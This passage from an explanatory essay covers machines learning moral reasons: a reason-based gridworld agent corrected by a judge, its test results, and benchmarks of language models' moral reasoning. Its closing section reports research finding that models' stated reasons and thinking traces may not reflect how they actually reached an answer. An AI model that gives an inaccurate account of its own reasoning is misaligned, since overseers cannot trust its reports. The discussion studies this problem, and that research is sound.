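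Suppose the agent has learned two rules, *Wait* (if someone is on the bridge, wait) and *Rescue* (if someone is drowning, rescue them), but no priority between them. Now a person on the bridge blocks its way to another who is drowning. $W$ contains these two facts and the statement that the agent can't both wait and rescue. There are four sets of rules it could accept.

| Rules accepted | Before the correction | After the correction |
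|---|---|---|
| None | Not proper: both rules bind | Not proper: *Rescue* binds |
| *Wait* | Proper | Not proper: *Rescue* defeats *Wait* |
| *Rescue* | Proper | Proper |
| Both | Not proper: they conflict | Not proper: they conflict |

Before the correction, there are two proper scenarios, so the agent picks one at random. Suppose it picks *Wait*. Baum and colleagues assume the agent already knows which next actions are compatible with each obligation. Waiting is compatible with every action except moving down onto the bridge. A filter, which they call a moral shield, removes that move, and the agent chooses from the other five actions.

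The judge then tells the agent that it should have rescued the person because someone was drowning. The agent checks whether it has the corresponding rule, and would add it if it didn't. It then ranks that rule above every rule in the set it acted on, which here means above *Wait*. In the same situation next time, only *Rescue* is a proper scenario, and the shield removes every action except moving down.

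The agent learns more from the judge's reason than it would from a verdict. The package also has to go south, so "you should have moved down" could come from a judge who cares about prompt delivery. To rule that out with verdicts alone, the agent would need a case in which the drowning person and the delivery point lie in different directions.

Baum and colleagues modelled this way of learning on Canavotto and Horty's *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022). If a machine learns its priorities piecemeal, nobody has to rank all the reasons in advance. GenEth also learned case by case, but its ethicist scored each action on every duty and left the program to find a principle. In Baum and colleagues' approach, the judge only has to say which reason should have taken priority.

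### What the tests showed

*Acting for the Right Reasons* contains no tests. Dargasz (2025) built and tested the agent in a master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. Dargasz distinguishes two kinds of obligation, constraints and goals. Not pushing people off the bridge is a constraint, which a shield enforces while the agent makes its delivery. Rescuing someone is a goal, so a separate neural network, trained only on rescues, takes control until nobody is left in the water. The judge was a program with both rules and the priority of rescuing already written into it.

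After training, Dargasz ran 1,000 test episodes in each of several settings. For the last two rows of this table, every episode began with the agent facing the dilemma on the bridge, collisions pushed people off half the time, and anyone in the water had a fixed chance of drowning at each step.

| Setting | Episodes with someone in the water | Rescues | Episodes with a conflict between rules | People pushed |
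|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 grid | 631 | 631 | 44 | 44 |
| 9 × 9 grid, three bridges | 577 | 568 | 40 | 40 |
| Dilemma, 10% chance of drowning | 1,000 | 761 | 1,000 | 456 |
| Dilemma, 30% chance of drowning | 1,000 | 413 | 1,000 | 450 |

The agent delivered its package in every episode. In the first two settings, the number of pushes matched the number of conflicts, as we would expect if the agent pushed people only when the judge's priority required it.

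Dargasz compared it with an agent that had no rules and learned from a weighted sum of rewards for delivering, rescuing and not pushing. On the smaller grid, this agent rescued someone in all 874 episodes where a person fell in, and it pushed nobody. It had learned that there was time to wait for the bridge to clear. It had also learned where people fell in, and went there to wait for them.

Dargasz counts this as overfitting, since a real robot couldn't rely on people drowning at a fixed speed in a known place. That's a fair criticism of the second agent, but the first agent still pushed people into the water when it could have waited a moment. Its rules don't take into account how likely anyone is to drown, so it acts the same way whether the chance is 10 per cent or 30. Dargasz sees an advantage in this, because a morally trivial change in the odds can't suddenly change the agent's behaviour,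 but admits that a large change perhaps should.

The tests show that the parts of the system work together, but very little about learning reasons, because there were only two reasons to learn and one priority between them, which a single correction can teach. With five reasons there would be 120 possible strict orders, and a judge might need to settle at least seven conflicts to identify the right one. Those 120 orders are still far fewer than the 61,920 additive rankings of five properties, because of an assumption built into the logic about how reasons combine.

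### What a correction leaves out

Suppose a machine starts with no rules and is put in the position of the woman with the child on the wall. It leaves for the appointment, and the judge says it should have stayed to prevent an injury. When the violent man asks his question, the machine already has the rule about injuries, so it misleads him and the judge has nothing to correct. The machine has learned structure C, on which only injuries matter. The judge may believe promises and truths matter too, but in this design a correction names only the reason that should have decided the case. Until a promise decides a case, as it might with the choir practice, the machine won't learn that promises count at all. A judge who also named the outweighed reasons could fix this.

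Suppose the judge does teach the machine about promises and truths, and it learns to rank injuries above each of them. It then faces the choice between the second child and the phone call, which has both a promise and a truth in its favour. In Horty's logic, the rule about injuries defeats each of the other two rules separately, so the machine must help the child. The logic has settled a question that the first two verdicts left open, since under structure B the promise and the truth together outweigh the injury.

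A judge who accepts B will therefore object that the machine should have made the call because it had promised to. The machine, which already ranks injuries above promises, then also ranks promises above injuries. By the definitions above, each rule now defeats the other, so neither binds when they conflict, and the machine is free to leave the first child on the wall. Baum and colleagues leave the problem of inconsistent feedback for future work, but this judge has been consistent. The machine would need a further rule, ranked above the rule about injuries, with "keeps a promise and tells a truth" as a single premise. Someone would first have to add that compound premise to the list of possible reasons.

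A different difficulty arises when two rules conflict for the first time. If the machine has no priority between them, it chooses at random. But it may already have a priority that nobody intended, because the update ranks the judge's reason above every rule the machine was acting on. For example, a robot might be keeping a toddler away from the road while talking loudly so that a deaf grandfather can hear. The judge says it should have whispered because a baby was asleep. The robot now ranks the baby's sleep above the grandfather's hearing, as the judge wanted, but also above the toddler's safety, which whispering did not threaten. If the baby is asleep the next time only a shout would stop the toddler, the robot will whisper. It would be safer to rank the judge's reason only above the rules it conflicted with.

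Even then, the thesis makes the order transitive, so if A outranks B and B outranks C, the agent concludes that A outranks C without having seen A and C compared. We often want this, but it's an assumption about reasons that the judge never stated.

The judge's choice of words also matters. Dargasz considers adding animals to the bridge world. "Someone is drowning" could then mean that a person is drowning or that any living being is. Both readings fit every case in the tests, but they have different implications for whether to rescue a dog. A further case would distinguish these readings, but none could distinguish reasons that always occur together. If a judge tells a robot to leave the biggest slice of cake because taking it would be impolite, the robot will never treat "biggest on offer" as its reason, although learning that reason would have produced the same behaviour. So teaching reasons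 can settle a choice between deontically equivalent theories, but only by giving the machine the judge's own answer.

Dargasz recognises that this gives the judge a great deal of authority, and suggests involving ethicists or starting the agent off with reasons that many moral theories share. Dargasz also warns that if the judge simply follows public opinion, the project may be committed to moral relativism without anyone noticing.

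The judge and the agent can also share a reason but disagree about what it requires. In the tests, the judge took the duty to rescue to mean going first to whoever fell in first. The rescue network had been rewarded for getting everyone out of the water as quickly as possible, so it went to the nearest person, sometimes someone the agent had just pushed in. The judge objected, citing the duty to rescue, which the agent had already accepted. Applying the update literally would have ranked the rescue rule above itself. Dargasz's agent ignores such corrections, which keeps its ranking consistent but leaves the disagreement unresolved.

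### Asking language models for their reasons

A language model has learned to write about morality from a vast amount of human text, so it doesn't need a judge to supply it with a vocabulary of reasons. Researchers have still mostly tested models on verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral abilities of language models. All but one tested verdicts, 48 per cent asked for justifications, and 33 per cent tested whether models could tell which facts of a case mattered. Three tested whether a model recognised that it needed more information.

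In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities argue that morally appropriate outputs aren't enough. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing such outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them "based on morally relevant considerations". A model that judges familiar cases correctly for irrelevant reasons may misjudge a new one. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the researchers works, they think evidence of competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale, for instance before anyone lets it help allocate organs for transplant.

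The largest of these tests of moral reasoning, *MoReBench* (2025), has 1,000 scenarios, some of them everyday dilemmas and others about an AI system acting on its own. For each scenario, a philosophically trained expert wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning about it, and a second expert reviewed them. The 23,018 criteria each have a weight from −3 to 3. Another language model checks which criteria a response meets. The main results come from 500 scenarios and concern the models' "thinking traces", the text a reasoning model produces before its final answer.

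| What the criteria test | Average of 14 models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7% | 32.1% | 69.1% |
| Reasoning clearly | 53.6% | 32.1% | 71.0% |
| Weighing considerations against each other | 47.9% | 26.9% | 65.1% |
| Giving helpful guidance | 50.1% | 27.0% | 71.1% |
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81.1% | 72.0% | 85.5% |

The averages here come from the individual models' scores. The paper's discussion gives lower averages for some rows, such as 41.5 per cent for weighing considerations. On either set of figures, the models did much better at avoiding harmful advice than at explaining how the considerations relate to one another. In a scenario about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to connect students' reliance on the tutor with the risk that they would play worse in tournaments.

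These were leading models in 2025 and their developers have since replaced them, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. Comparisons between companies are also doubtful, because the graders saw the actual traces for models with open weights but usually saw a generated summary for closed models, which may have left out considerations that were in the original.

For 30 of the scenarios, some experts wrote high-quality reasoning for one conclusion and others wrote it for the opposite conclusion. The two groups scored almost equally, at 0.53 and 0.55. So, unlike in a test of verdicts alone, a model can score well for its reasons whichever verdict it reaches, and it won't score well for a popular verdict with poor reasons.

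Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, asked six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to list the morally relevant features of a case, weight them, say why each mattered, reach a conclusion and name any missing information. They gave the same task to members of the public and chose the best human response to each case. In the first experiment, 590 people compared pairs of responses to 12 published cases without knowing which came from a machine. No model did significantly worse than the human responses on any question. GPT-4o had the largest lead in identifying relevant features, where the results imply people would prefer its list to the human one about 58 per cent of the time. It was also the only model to beat the human responses at explaining why the features mattered, though by a smaller margin.

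Published cases usually mention little besides what matters morally, which makes the relevant features easier to identify. For a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote new cases that mixed these features with irrelevant details. Several models did significantly worse than people at picking out what mattered. In Dietrich and List's terms, the models no longer had a short list of admissible properties and had to find the relevant ones themselves.

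### Is the stated reason the operative one?

All of these tests grade what a model writes. A model that lists the right considerations may still have reached its verdict in some other way, just as some of Cushman and colleagues' participants explained their ratings with principles that didn't fit those ratings. Language models also get plenty of practice at producing plausible text during training.

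A second part of *MoReBench* tests whether models can reason according to a specified moral theory in 150 scenarios. On average, they met 65.9 per cent of the criteria for Kantian reasoning and 64.8 per cent for utilitarian reasoning. The same model can evidently make a decent case from either theory when asked. If it offers a Kantian justification without being asked, we therefore can't conclude that its verdict depended on Kantian considerations.

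Thinking traces come before the answer, but they may not give a better view of the reasons behind it. *MoReBench* found only a weak link between models' scores on their traces and their scores on their final responses. The correlation across models was 0.21, or 0.47 after a correction for length, and neither figure was statistically significant. Even a perfect correlation would only show that models with thorough traces also write thorough answers, not that the considerations in a trace produced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, studied this question for reasoning models in general and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

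Contrast cases can help show whether a stated reason affects a model's verdict. Suppose a model advises the woman to stay because the child could be hurt. We can add a thick mattress under the wall and ask again. If the model still says she must stay and miss her appointment, its advice did not depend only on the danger to the child. We can also change something that shouldn't matter. Kilov and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers reversed models' moral verdicts by rewording a case without altering its moral content. Those verdicts depended partly on the wording, whatever moral reasons the models would have given.

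The agent on the bridge seems to avoid only part of this problem. Its display shows which rule is binding, and that rule determines whether the shield or the rescue network controls the agent, but not where the network steers it. In one of Dargasz's tests, people fell in at a particular spot on the lower shore, and the agent completed the rescue in 536 of the 537 episodes in which someone fell in. Dargasz then moved the spot to a bridge. The agent's rules stayed the same, but it completed the rescue in only 99 of 396 such episodes, because it kept heading for the old spot. The agent set off for the right reason, but the network had most likely learned a route to the place where people used to fall in.
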